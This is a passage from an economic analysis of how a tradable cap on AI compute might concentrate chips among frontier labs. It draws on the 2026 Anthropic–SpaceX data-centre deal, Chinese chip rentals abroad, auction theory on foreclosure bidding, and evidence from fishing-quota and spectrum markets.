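In one 2026 transaction, compute seems to have moved from a weaker competitor to a stronger one. In May, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The data centre has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and draws over 300 megawatts. Its owner, SpaceX, also develops the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude.

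SpaceX gave the terms in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Under the terms quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays 1.25 billion dollars a month until May 2029, after lower payments in the first two months, and either side can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. The agreements also cover part of a second SpaceX data centre, Colossus 2.

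Anthropic seems to be paying a high price for compute. Its payment covers Colossus 1, which Epoch AI puts at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the payment were for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, twice the market price of an H100 in October. The actual price is lower, but it would match the October price only if Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 provided about 320,000 more H100-equivalents.

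Colossus 1 made up roughly half of the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Adding it to Anthropic's total for that date would raise Anthropic's compute by about a quarter. In that sense, capacity moved from the fifth-place developer to the third-place one.

But SpaceXAI was giving up capacity it no longer needed. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The S-1 describes the arrangement as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity" and says SpaceX may reclaim capacity for its own projects. It also says the company was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. SpaceX plans to expand that site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what SpaceXAI was using at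 the end of 2025.

Anthropic's rent may help SpaceX keep competing in AI. SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in one quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Three months of rent at the full rate comes to $3.75 billion.

Under a binding cap, SpaceX could not rent out one data centre and expand another unless it bought allowances for the new chips. SpaceXAI would have to give up each unit of compute that Anthropic rented, or replace it at the market price. The 2026 deal shows that Anthropic would pay more than SpaceXAI for spare capacity, but not which company would pay more for the compute that SpaceXAI uses to train Grok.

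### Chinese labs renting abroad

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese companies rent them in other countries. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated in November 2026 that these rentals supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute. Rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters than chips made in China, which makes them more useful for training large models. ChinaTalk estimated that rentals supplied about a third of China's compute suitable for training the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025.

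ChinaTalk calls these figures, which come from a model, illustrative, and in April its estimate for remote access was more than a third of all Chinese compute. But other evidence also points to large-scale rentals. Data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. An analysis by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found signs that four Chinese labs had used Blackwell chips for six of their leading models. Chinese labs can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

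On 16 November the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, issued a rule against such rentals. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Existing data centres have 90 days to comply. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems.

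How much compute this will take from Chinese labs depends on enforcement. One company provides 69 per cent of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor. ChinaTalk thinks that company is ByteDance, which owns TikTok and could claim the exemption for recommender systems. Chips have also reached Chinese firms through intermediaries. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of the rented compute that the rule blocks would set back China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

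When several Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, they rented them in other countries. This supports the claim that frontier developers will go to considerable lengths to get compute. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes the leading Chinese labs as globally competitive despite having fewer resources, so they fit the definition of frontier labs used here. The rentals do not support the claim that one leader would outbid everyone, because these companies were trying to catch up with American ones.

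The size of the rentals is also a poor guide to what the labs would bid in an open market. Export controls pushed Chinese demand abroad by making chips scarce at home. And if ChinaTalk is right about ByteDance, some of the rented chips may be used to recommend videos to TikTok users.

Overall, the evidence that compute flows to one leader is weak. The largest labs are closely matched, and those behind are well funded. Anthropic took over a competitor's data centre in 2026, but that competitor was expanding elsewhere, and Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI and DeepMind.

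### Research and customers compete for the same chips

A lab that wins more allowances still has to decide how to use them. Most AI chips can both train and run models, so a lab can shift much of its compute between research and serving customers.

Suppose a lab uses r units of compute for research and c units for customers, and can buy or sell compute at a full price p. Let R′(r) be the value of one more unit in research and C′(c) the value of one more unit in serving customers. The lab does best when

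R′(r) = C′(c) = p.

If another unit of compute for research were worth more than the market price p, the lab would buy compute or divert it from serving customers. If it were worth less, the lab would do less research and sell the allowances or serve more customers. The lab therefore faces the same market price for research as for every other use of compute, even when it already owns the allowances.

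A higher price can then move the balance either way. Suppose a lab uses 25 units for research and 25 for customers at a price of 1, and the price rises to 2.15, as it does in the leader example when the cap halves total use. These elasticities are invented:

| Research elasticity | Customer elasticity | Research use | Customer use | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 19.9 | 14.6 | 58% |
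| 0.5 | 0.5 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6 | 19.9 | 42% |

The labs in every row buy 34 or 35 units, so other bidders in the market would see almost no difference between them. But the lab in the first row does over a third more research than the lab in the last.

How AI companies actually split their compute is known only roughly. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, after giving a larger share to R&D in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025. R&D in these estimates covers much more than training released models. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI explain that companies also use compute for experiments, generating artificial training data and models they never release.

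A company can do much more research even as research takes a smaller share of its compute. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI gave 60 per cent of its compute to R&D in 2024 and 50 per cent a year later. Its R&D compute would still have grown from about 230,000 to 870,000 H100-equivalents, because its total compute grew so fast. Under a fixed cap, OpenAI could get that kind of growth only by outbidding other users or taking compute from its own customers.

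In 2026 much of the new demand for compute came from customers. Anthropic had been rationing access to Claude and presented the SpaceX deal as a way to relax those limits. On the day of the announcement, it doubled how much subscribers could use its programming tool, Claude Code, in each five-hour period. Its head of compute, Tom Brown, wrote that the company would use Colossus for inference.

The SpaceX deal may give Anthropic more compute for research even if the SpaceX chips themselves are used for inference. If Anthropic moves customers to Colossus, it can do research on the chips elsewhere that would otherwise have served them. A promise to use one data centre for inference therefore does not limit a lab's research.

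Anthropic's earlier rationing also suggests that it valued research highly, since it limited paying customers' use while using most of its compute budget for research and training. But many of those customers paid a fixed monthly fee, so serving them more would have brought in little immediate revenue. Anthropic may therefore have been weighing research against customer use that earned it almost nothing extra.

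Some compute is harder to move from serving customers to training or research. A company can serve customers from many smaller sites, but training a frontier model requires a large cluster of connected chips. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI may be unable to redirect to research.

The claim that trade would send compute to capabilities research is therefore the least certain of the three. The labs' research budgets are large, and chips bought to serve customers can free other chips for experiments. But serving customers accounts for about half of OpenAI's compute use, and Anthropic said it rented Colossus 1 for that purpose. A frontier lab could bid high for compute for either research or customers, and a cap on total compute would not distinguish between them unless it also limited the share used for research.

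## How rivalry raises a frontier lab's bid

The bids described so far depend on what a lab would do with the compute, such as running experiments or serving customers. Under a fixed cap, each unit a lab buys is also one that nobody else can use, so a lab in a race may bid partly to keep compute from a rival. Foreclosure value is what the buyer gains from a rival not having the unit, apart from any use the buyer makes of it. The most a lab would pay for an allowance is the value of using the compute, minus the compute's ordinary cost, plus the foreclosure value.

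Foreclosure value is probably small in today's growing chip market, because a company that loses one order can place another. Under a cap, that company could get more compute only from another allowance holder.

### Paying to keep a rival out

In the standard analysis, Gilbert and Newbery (1982) compared what a monopolist and a newcomer would each spend to patent a new technology. They concluded that the monopolist would spend more, patent the technology first to keep the newcomer out, and so continue to dominate the industry.

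The same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose a government auctions a block of allowances just large enough to train one frontier model. The leader has no use for the block itself. It earns 100 if it stays alone in the market. If a rival gets the block, the leader earns 40 and the rival earns 30.

The rival will bid up to 30, and the leader will bid up to 60 because it would lose that much if the rival won. If bids rise in steps, the leader wins at just over 30 and keeps almost 70, more than the 40 it would earn with a competitor. Its whole bid is foreclosure value, because it leaves the block idle. If it could also earn 10 by using the block, it would bid up to 70.

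In general, let M be the leader's profit if it stays alone, L its profit if the rival enters, and F the rival's profit. The leader bids up to M − L and the rival up to F, so the leader wins if

M > L + F.

The leader therefore wins if one company would earn more alone than two competitors would earn together. This is often true, because competition lowers prices. It can be false if the rival would serve customers whom the leader cannot reach. If the leader earned 80 and the rival earned 35 after entry, the leader would bid only 20 and the rival would win.

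McAfee (1999), in *Four Issues in Auctions and Market Design*, gives a more general form of the condition. When two companies bid for one item, the item goes to the one whose winning gives the two companies the larger combined profit. Customers do not bid, so their gains have no effect on the result. Suppose competition in the example would save customers 50. The total gain to companies and customers would then be 120 with the rival in the market and 100 without it, but the leader would still win.

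Borenstein (1988), in *On the Efficiency of Competitive Markets for Operating Licenses*, argues that the companies that can profit most from broadcasting licences or airport landing slots need not be the ones whose use of them benefits society most, whether a government auctions them, sells them or allows resale. The gains from trade in the earlier compute examples measured only the private value to the buyer and the seller. If a leading lab buys allowances partly to hold back a rival, some of its gain is the rival's loss.

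### Foreclosure when there are many allowances

A compute cap would be divided into many allowances, and a rival could buy them from any holder. Excluding the rival would therefore cost much more than in the single-block example.

Suppose the cap is 50 units, the leader and the rival are the only bidders, and the rival needs 10 units to train a competing model. The rival can pay up to 3 per unit. To keep the rival below 10 units, the leader must hold at least 41. If the leader buys all 41 at 3 each, it pays 123, about twice the 60 that exclusion is worth. But if it already holds 35 units for its own work, it needs six more, which cost 18. Exclusion is therefore cheapest for a leader that already uses most of the capped compute.

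If some compute users do not compete with the leader, part of each unit the leader buys comes from them. If all users other than the leader respond equally to price, they give up compute in proportion to how much they use. If rival labs account for 40 per cent of that use, each allowance the leader buys takes 0.4 units from its rivals and 0.6 from everyone else.

In the earlier leader example, with a cap of 50 units, the leader used 34.1 units and an allowance cost about 1.15. Suppose now that the leader also gains 1 for every unit its rivals lose. Each allowance then has a foreclosure value of 0.4. The leader keeps buying until the value of using one more unit is 0.4 below the full price, so

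50 × (p − 0.4)^(−0.5) + 50 × p^(−1.5) = 50.

The full price rises from 2.15 to about 2.33, and the leader's use rises from 34.1 to 36.0 units. If all the other users were rivals, the foreclosure value would be 1 and the leader would use 38.6 units. The leader would not leave compute idle in either case, because using another unit is still worth more to it than the ordinary cost of 1.

Under some conditions, a company does buy capacity and leave it unused. *Competition for Scarce Resources* (Eső, Nocke and White, 2007) models equal companies that first divide a fixed amount of production capacity and then compete for customers. It assumes that the division maximizes the companies' combined profit, as it would after free bargaining or certain kinds of auction.

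Suppose two companies sell a product at a price of 900 − Q, where Q is their combined output. Producing q units costs a company q²/2, and each unit requires one allowance. Without a cap, each would produce 225 units.

| Total allowances | First company holds | Second company holds | Left idle | Combined output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 400 |
| 420 | 210 | 210 | 0 | 420 |
| 430 | 150 | 280 | 30 | 400 |
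| 450 | 150 | 300 | 50 | 400 |

Up to 420 allowances, the companies do best by sharing them equally and using them all. Above 420, they earn more if one company holds a large surplus. With 430 allowances, an equal split gives them a combined profit of 155,875, and the unequal split gives 157,500. The larger company leaves 30 allowances idle because extra output would lower the price of everything it sells, and the smaller company cannot expand without more allowances.

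In this model, companies hoard allowances when the cap is loose or only slightly tight, but leave none idle when it is well below what they want to use. The model covers only competition for customers, so it leaves out the possibility that a lab might hold idle allowances to slow down a rival's research.

### Auctions in which every purchase harms the other bidders

In the example with one block of allowances, only the leader had something to lose if the other bidder won. When several labs are racing, each may be worse off whenever another gains compute. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyses sales of this kind.

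In their model, buyer j values the item at π_j and loses α_ij if buyer i gets it instead. If j expects i to win otherwise, j will pay up to

π_j + α_ij.

A lab's bid therefore depends on who would otherwise get the compute. The lab might bid much more to keep it from its closest competitor than from a company that would use it to recommend videos.

Suppose three labs each value a block of compute at 10, and each loses 8 if another lab gets it. In an ordinary auction, each is willing to bid 18. The winner pays about 18 for something worth 10, so it ends up about 8 worse off than if the block had never gone on sale. The other two labs also lose 8 each. The high bids conceal that the sale does the labs more harm than good. Even before the payment, the winner gains 10 and the other two lose 16 in total.

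The seller can earn more by keeping the block. It asks each lab for slightly less than 8 in return for a promise not to sell, and warns that if one lab refuses to pay, another will get the block. Each lab prefers to pay, so the seller collects almost 24 instead of 18. Jehiel and colleagues prove that the seller earns the most by keeping the item if every possible sale would harm the other potential buyers, in total, by more than the item is worth to its buyer.

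The title of Jehiel and colleagues' paper refers to Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no direct use for these weapons but feared that other countries would get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1994 it received 900 million dollars from the United States, including 350 million towards dismantling them. Russia was thought to have cancelled about the same amount of Ukrainian debt. Jehiel and colleagues offer their model as an explanation of one economic element in Ukraine's decision. Giving up the weapons also saved Ukraine the large cost of maintaining them.

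The most profitable scheme depends on threats that a seller may not want to carry out. A government would struggle to convince a lab that it would punish non-payment by giving compute to the lab's competitor. If buyers can pay one another, they can also usually do better by agreeing among themselves than by accepting the seller's terms.

The seller may not know the buyers' values either. One of the paper's examples has two buyers, with values and harms equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The most profitable scheme raises the minimum value required for a sale from one half to three quarters and charges at least one eighth even to a buyer with no chance of winning. The seller still gains by selling less often, but it may sometimes refuse a sale that would have raised everyone's combined payoff.

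The analysis implies that high auction prices under a compute cap are a poor measure of what the compute is worth to the labs as a group. Labs that bid aggressively for allowances may still prefer that a government issue fewer. In the three-lab example, each lab would pay up to 18 for the block, but all three would be better off if nobody could buy it.

### Market power and exclusion in permit markets

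A leader large enough to exclude a rival is also large enough to affect the allowance price. Each extra allowance it buys raises the price of those it still has to buy, which gives it a reason to buy fewer. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled one large company trading with many small ones. Montero (2009) explains in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, a survey of later work, that the outcome in this setting is efficient only if the large company receives exactly the number of permits it would use in a competitive market. If it receives fewer, it buys too little to keep the price down, and if it receives more, it sells too little to keep the price up.

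If the leader can move the price, the initial allocation affects final use, unlike in Montgomery's model. The table shows the leader's compute use in the earlier example under a cap of 50 units, with the remaining allowances going to the other users. The last column adds the foreclosure value of 0.4 per allowance.

| Allowances the leader receives free | Leader ignores its effect on the price | Leader allows for its effect on the price | Same, with foreclosure value |
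|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.1 | 28.0 | 28.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 31.9 | 33.0 |
| 34.1 | 34.1 | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| 50 | 34.1 | 43.6 | 45.3 |

A leader that must buy all its allowances ends up with 28.0 units, while one that starts with the whole cap keeps 43.6. In the first two rows, the foreclosure value offsets only part of the leader's reluctance to push up the price. Giving most allowances to smaller users could therefore limit concentration if the leader is large enough to move the price and uses that power.

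Banking weakens this restraint. Montero describes a model in which a large company and a group of small ones can bank permits. A large buyer struggles to keep the price down because the other holders know that it will buy more later, so they wait for a higher price. In a numerical example, a large buyer that starts with no saved permits lowers the initial price only from 0.449 to 0.429, while a large seller that starts with all the saved permits raises it by 55 per cent. If users can bank compute allowances, a leader that has to buy them may end up close to the competitive 34.1 units, while one that starts with more than it needs can still restrict supply.

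Large companies may also buy permits to raise their competitors' costs. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) extends Hahn's model to a large company that sells the same product as the small ones. When the large company holds more permits, fewer are left for its competitors, so they produce less and the price of the product rises. The competitors stay in business, unlike the excluded rival in the patent example. A lab could similarly hold extra allowances so that other labs have to charge more for access to their models.

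Montero doubts that this changes trade much. In his example, a large company has market power over both permits and the final product. Both prices rise above their competitive levels, but the company buys and sells no more permits than a competitive company would. It keeps the product price high by producing less, so it needs fewer permits, which offsets its reason to hold more. He acknowledges that the exact balance is partly due to the numbers he chose.

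Real pollution markets show little evidence of exclusion. In the US sulphur dioxide programme, four companies received 43 per cent of the allowances for 1995–99. Montero reports that total emissions stayed close to the path a competitive market would produce. The four companies bought heavily from 2000 but also sold many allowances, which would make little sense for a company trying to use its buying power. Comparing allowance prices directly with companies' marginal costs would be a better test, but no study he reviewed had done this.

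In 2000 and 2001, electricity companies used unusually high prices in a Californian market for nitrogen oxide permits to justify higher bids in the electricity market, according to a study Montero cites. This strategy relied on the permit market having few trades and on the possibility that regulators would review the companies' costs. A company did not need to hold many permits or keep them from competitors.

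Power companies are also an imperfect comparison for AI labs. A power company that loses sales one year can usually compete again the next, but a lab may fear that a competitor's lead will last.

### When a smaller lab outbids the leader

A newcomer is harder to keep out when there are several leaders, because they all benefit when one of them pays to exclude it. Suppose a newcomer would gain 30 from getting a block of compute, and two leading labs would each lose 20 if it did. The leaders would lose 40 together, but neither will bid more than 20 alone, so the newcomer wins the block.

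McAfee finds this effect in two models of companies bidding for small additions to their capacity. If the industry already has at least two large companies, the new capacity goes to the smallest company or to a newcomer. He also describes how existing mobile phone companies in Hong Kong opposed an auction of more radio spectrum, even though they could have bid. Companies hoping to enter the market wanted the auction, apparently because they expected to be able to compete.

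Eső and colleagues reach a different result because companies in their model divide all the capacity at once. This distinction could matter for a compute cap, because McAfee's models resemble a small increase in the cap after companies already hold long-lasting allowances, while an annual auction of the whole cap is closer to Eső and colleagues' model.

Repeated sales also make it harder to keep a rival out. *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations* (Krishna, 1993) shows that a monopoly may not survive when capacity becomes available in stages, because keeping a rival out now affects the cost of keeping it out later. To illustrate, take the earlier example, in which the leader bids up to 60 and the rival up to 30, and suppose the government sells three blocks one after another and the rival needs only one to enter.

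At the last sale, the leader will bid up to 60 and can win for 30. At the second sale, it will still have to pay another 30 later, so blocking the rival is worth only 30 to it, no more than the rival would pay. At the first sale, the leader would have to spend the full 60 at the next two sales, so blocking is worth nothing to it and the rival can buy the first block for almost nothing.

Krishna finds that this effect can be so strong that the monopolist deters entry only at the final stage. The result depends on when capacity arrives, how much arrives early, how long companies spend acquiring it relative to the life of the industry, and how much they discount future profits. Frequent sales of short-lived compute allowances would tend to make exclusion expensive, because the leader would have to keep outbidding its rivals.

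Selling in stages does not always protect smaller companies. In a later paper, *Auctions with endogenous valuations*, Krishna (1999) studied two bidders that start out equal. One ends up with all the capacity if payoffs at the final stage are convex, meaning each extra unit adds more than the one before. Production that becomes cheaper at larger scale is not enough to cause this.

Gilbert and Newbery's result also assumes that research spending reliably produces an invention. They suggested informally that the result would hold even when research might fail. Reinganum (1983) challenged that claim in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*. If the winner takes most of the new market, an established company can have less reason than a challenger to invest in research, because success replaces profits it already earns.

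Suppose a leader earns 40 from its current model and a follower earns nothing. A new model would earn its builder 100 and make the old one worthless. A block of compute gives its buyer a 10 per cent chance of building the new model. If each company can buy a block without affecting the other's supply, the leader gains about 0.1 × (100 − 40) = 6 from buying one, while the follower gains about 10.

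Under a cap with only one block available, the leader has more at stake. If it buys the block, its expected profit is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46. If the follower buys it, the leader's expected profit is 0.9 × 40 = 36. The leader will therefore bid up to 10, the same as the follower, so the fixed supply removes the follower's advantage in this example. If instead the follower's success would leave the leader with 20 and earn the follower only 60, the leader would bid up to 8 and the follower up to 6.

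The importance of a small lead also depends on how research works. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* contrasts two groups of earlier models. In one, past research does not affect a company's current chance of success, so nobody can pull ahead and companies compete until one makes the discovery. In the other, progress is certain, and even a tiny lead lets the leader discourage its rivals while behaving like a monopolist. AI research probably falls in between, since a lab builds on earlier work but cannot be sure its next large training run will succeed.

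A follower may get more use out of an extra unit of compute because it has less to begin with. Suppose another unit is worth 2 to the leader and 8 to the follower, and the leader would lose 4 if the follower got it. The leader bids up to 6 and the follower up to 8, so the follower wins despite the leader's foreclosure value. A follower can also have foreclosure value if it fears that more compute would put the leader too far ahead to catch.

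Salant (1982) raised another objection to the patent result in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. The result assumes that companies cannot sell patent rights. If they can, a newcomer that is better at research wins the race, because the monopolist can buy the patent afterwards instead of outspending the newcomer.

Resale would protect a smaller lab less in an allowance market, where nobody has to invent the allowance. If the rival in the original example bought the block, the leader could offer it any amount between 30 and 60 for the allowances, and both would gain, because their combined profit would still be highest with the leader alone in the market. The rival is better protected by its ability to try to buy allowances from every other holder, since the leader would have to outbid it throughout the market.

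### Which conditions hold among AI labs

A binding cap would fix the amount of compute available to covered users, which is the most basic condition for foreclosure. This condition would be weaker if a rival could use compute outside the cap or achieve the same results with less compute.

Foreclosure value would be diluted at first because many of the allowances a lab bought would come from users other than its rivals. If everyone else responded equally to price, Epoch AI's estimates of chip use at the end of 2025 imply that for each allowance OpenAI bought, the four other leading American labs combined would lose 0.31 to 0.43 of an allowance. Google DeepMind, the largest of them, would lose only 0.11 to 0.15. A tight cap could raise these fractions if it drove advertisers and smaller companies out of the market before the frontier labs.

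Several leading labs are also closely matched, so each would probably rely partly on the others to exclude newcomers. But if only two labs could afford to stay at the frontier, each would receive the full benefit of holding back the other, and the conditions would be much closer to the two-bidder example.

Compute owners have so far supplied their competitors, as SpaceX and Google did with Anthropic. These deals suggest that neither owner put a high value on denying compute to Anthropic. But Anthropic had other suppliers, so refusing would have achieved less than it would under a cap.

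It is unclear whether one lab alone would earn more than two competing labs combined. Competition probably lowers prices, but two labs may also attract different customers and help the market grow. It is also unclear whether extra compute adds more to a leader's research or a follower's. The leading Chinese labs remain competitive with fewer resources, which suggests that a small lead in compute does not determine which lab wins.

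The most important unknown is how much labs think they would lose by coming second. If they expect that the first company to build some future system will gain a lasting advantage, foreclosure value could exceed the value of using the compute. If they expect several companies to share a growing market, foreclosure value could be close to zero. Their purchases so far do not show which they expect, because a lab that wants to use more compute and a lab that wants to keep it from others would both buy more.

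## What trade did to ownership in fisheries and radio spectrum

For decades, companies have bought and sold capped rights to catch fish and use radio frequencies. In both markets, regulators worried that a few large companies would end up with most of the rights, and tried several ways to prevent it.

### Why trade shrinks a fishing fleet

A regulator can set a total allowable catch for the year to protect a fish stock. *Fair Shares* (2026), from the Center for Agriculture and Food Systems, defines a catch share programme as one that gives each holder an exclusive right to part of that total. If holders can sell their shares, the right is called an individual transferable quota, or ITQ. A holder with 2 per cent of a 1,000-ton limit may catch 20 tons that year.

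Trade saves money partly by letting owners retire boats. Suppose two owners each have quota for 50 tons and a boat that costs 200,000 dollars a year to keep. Either boat could catch all 100 tons. If one owner sells the quota to the other and scraps the boat, together they save 200,000 dollars a year and the catch stays the same. They would save just as much if one leased quota to the other, or if both fished from one boat, so the number of boats can fall much faster than the number of owners.

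### Clams on the US east coast

In 1990 the fishery for two kinds of clam, surf clams and ocean quahogs, became the first in the United States to get transferable quotas. It had so many boats that a small part of the fleet could have caught the whole annual quota, according to *Clams and Quahogs* (1992), a law review article. For more than a decade, regulators had barred new surf clam vessels and restricted how long the existing ones could fish. By the mid-1980s each vessel could fish for only 25 days a year, according to a case study by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

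About 128 vessels harvested clams under the old rules. Roughly 21 to 25 would have been enough, and using only that many would have saved around $11 to $13 million a year in 1990 prices. By the end of the decade the fleet had shrunk to fewer than 50 vessels, according to the National Academies' *Sharing the Fish* (1999).

Changes in ownership were harder to see because one owner could hold quota under several names. Official records showed that the number of surf clam quota holders fell by 17 per cent between 1990 and 2002, and the number of quahog holders by 34 per cent. In *Individual Fishing Quotas* (2002), the General Accounting Office (GAO) combined holdings that the same family or company controlled under different names. On that count, surf clam owners fell from 59 to 42 and quahog owners from 48 to 29. One owner controlled 27 per cent of the surf clam quota under 12 names. Concentration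 may have been higher still, because banks held another 21 per cent on behalf of owners whom GAO could not identify.

Trade removed many smaller owners but did not produce a dominant one, and the largest share of the quota changed little. A foreign-owned processing company controlled nearly a quarter of the quota from the start, through an American who had bought its boats just before the programme began. In 2016–17 the largest surf clam holder had 28 per cent and the largest quahog holder 22 per cent, according to the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Atlantic Surfclam and Ocean Quahog Excessive Shares Amendment* (2019).

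US law forbids anyone from acquiring an "excessive share" of a fishing quota, but for 32 years the clam programme had no definition of the term. Officials relied on antitrust law instead, but told GAO they had never referred a case to the Justice Department. When the council drafted a holding limit, some industry representatives proposed 95 per cent, arguing that clam companies could not control the price of the final product.

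The ownership limits that took effect after NOAA's *Fisheries of the Northeastern United States; Amendment 20* (2022) are 35 per cent of the surf clam quota and 40 per cent of the quahog quota. No owner exceeded them, so nobody had to sell. Officials count close relatives' quota together and count a business's whole quota against each part-owner.

Separate limits apply to the tags that quota holders receive each year for the clams they may land. One company may acquire up to 65 per cent of the surf clam tags and 70 per cent of the quahog tags. These limits are much higher than those on quota ownership because a few processing plants lease tags from many owners and pass them to the boats that supply the plants. Under these limits, two companies could control all the fishing in a year even if neither owned more than 35 per cent of the quota.

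In its January 2026 *Request for Proposals* for improving the clam quota programme, the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council reports "virtually no new entrants" in recent decades and says companies used only about a third of each quota in 2025. The unused quota looks like the hoarding in Eső and colleagues' model, where a large company leaves rights idle when the cap is loose. But weak demand for clams would leave quota unused too. A newcomer also needs a plant willing to buy its catch, so cheap quota alone would not be enough for it to enter.

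### Halibut and sablefish in Alaska

The council that manages Alaska's halibut and sablefish expected from the beginning that owners of larger boats, which probably had lower costs, could buy out everyone else. When transferable quotas began in 1995, the rules limited one person's holding to between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of the halibut quota, depending on the area, and to 1 per cent of the sablefish quota. They also divided quota into classes by boat length and banned trade between the classes.

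Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski, in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*, reviewed the first 20 years. From 1995 to 2014 the number of halibut boats fell by 73 per cent and the number of sablefish boats by 67 per cent. Owners declined more slowly:

| Fishery | Years | Fall in number of quota owners | Holding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
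| Surf clam | 1990–2002 | 29% | None |
| Ocean quahog | 1990–2002 | 40% | None |
| Alaska halibut | 1995–2014 | 44% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Alaska sablefish | 1995–2014 | 21% | 1% |

Owners left fisheries with holding limits about as fast as they left fisheries without them, but the limits restricted how concentrated ownership could become. A 1 per cent limit requires at least 100 owners, while the later 35 per cent limit on surf clams could be met with three.

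The ban on trade between boat classes also seems to have worked. Boats under 35 feet made up 38 per cent of the halibut fleet before the programme and an average of 35 per cent afterwards. Regulators later let owners use some quota on boats of a different class, and part of the catch then moved to medium-sized boats, so the ban had evidently been preventing trades that owners wanted to make. By imposing it, the council gave up some of the savings that a freer market would have produced.

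A third rule, meant to stop people from owning quota and living off the rent, failed. The council required owners to be on board while their fish were caught, but it exempted most of those who had received quota in 1995. The exemption also covered any quota these owners bought later, so they could hire skippers to fish that too. Hired skippers caught 13 per cent of the halibut in 1995 and 46 per cent in 2010. The quota owner typically took 50 to 60 per cent of the revenue.

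Szymkowiak and colleagues caution that these figures are descriptive. They compared each fishery with its own average for 1992–94 and had no similar fishery without quotas as a control. The total allowable catch also fell in the later years, which gave owners another reason to share boats.

### How secure shares slowed the race to fish

Before 1995, halibut crews caught the year's limit within days. The season closed when the limit was reached, so a crew that waited would lose its fish to someone else. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith explain in *Slowing the race to fish* that such races lead owners to invest too much in boats. The races also caused accidents and lost gear, and they flooded processing plants with fish that had to be frozen. Under transferable quotas, the halibut season grew to more than eight months, and the fresh share of production rose from 15 per cent in 1994 to 46 per cent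 in 2001.

Birkenbach and colleagues' *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (2017) tested whether this happens generally. It examined 39 US fisheries and compared those that adopted catch shares with control fisheries that did not, which gives stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. It found that catch shares lengthened fishing seasons. Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017) quoted Smith calling this the first "broad systematic evidence" that catch shares slow the race. In fisheries with several species, though, crews sometimes caught the less valuable ones faster to leave more time for the others.

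The study did not test whether quota ended up with large companies. Birkenbach, writing for NOAA Sea Grant, treats that question as a separate part of the debate. If secure shares stopped fishing crews from racing, though, they might also stop AI labs from racing under a compute cap, even if a few labs held most of the allowances.

Whether allowances would slow a race between labs depends on why the labs are racing. A halibut crew hurried because others would take the fish. Once the crew had a guaranteed share of the catch, a fish caught in October was worth as much as one caught in March, and perhaps more if it could be sold fresh. Allowances would remove the same kind of hurry under a compute cap. If a government set a yearly total and let labs draw on it until it ran out, each lab would rush to use compute early. A lab with its own allowances could wait.

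A lab may also hurry because the first to build a new system gains something that the second does not. Suppose two labs each hold 12 allowances for the year. Each can use one a month, or spend 10 on extra chips and use all 12 in six months. The first to finish gains 100.

| | Other lab takes its time | Other lab hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab takes its time | 50 | 20 |
| Lab hurries | 70 | 40 |

The table shows a lab's expected gain if each lab has an even chance of winning when both move at the same speed, and a lab that hurries alone wins four times out of five. Each lab gains more by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and each expects 40 instead of 50. This happens even though the allowances are secure throughout, because they guarantee each lab its compute but not the prize.

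A cap could still slow this second kind of race by limiting how fast labs can work. If it covered installed chips instead of yearly use, neither lab could use a year's compute in six months. The limit itself would cause the slowdown, and a lab could still speed up by buying allowances from others.

If officials base free quotas on past catches, crews also have a reason to catch more during the years that will count. Szymkowiak and colleagues chose their baseline years partly to avoid such a surge. Labs that expected free allowances in proportion to past compute would likewise have a reason to use more compute before a cap began.

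### The US spectrum cap and its repeal

Two phone companies that use the same radio frequencies in the same place interfere with each other. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) therefore licenses blocks of spectrum, measured in megahertz, and has auctioned the licences since 1994. Companies can resell them if the FCC approves.

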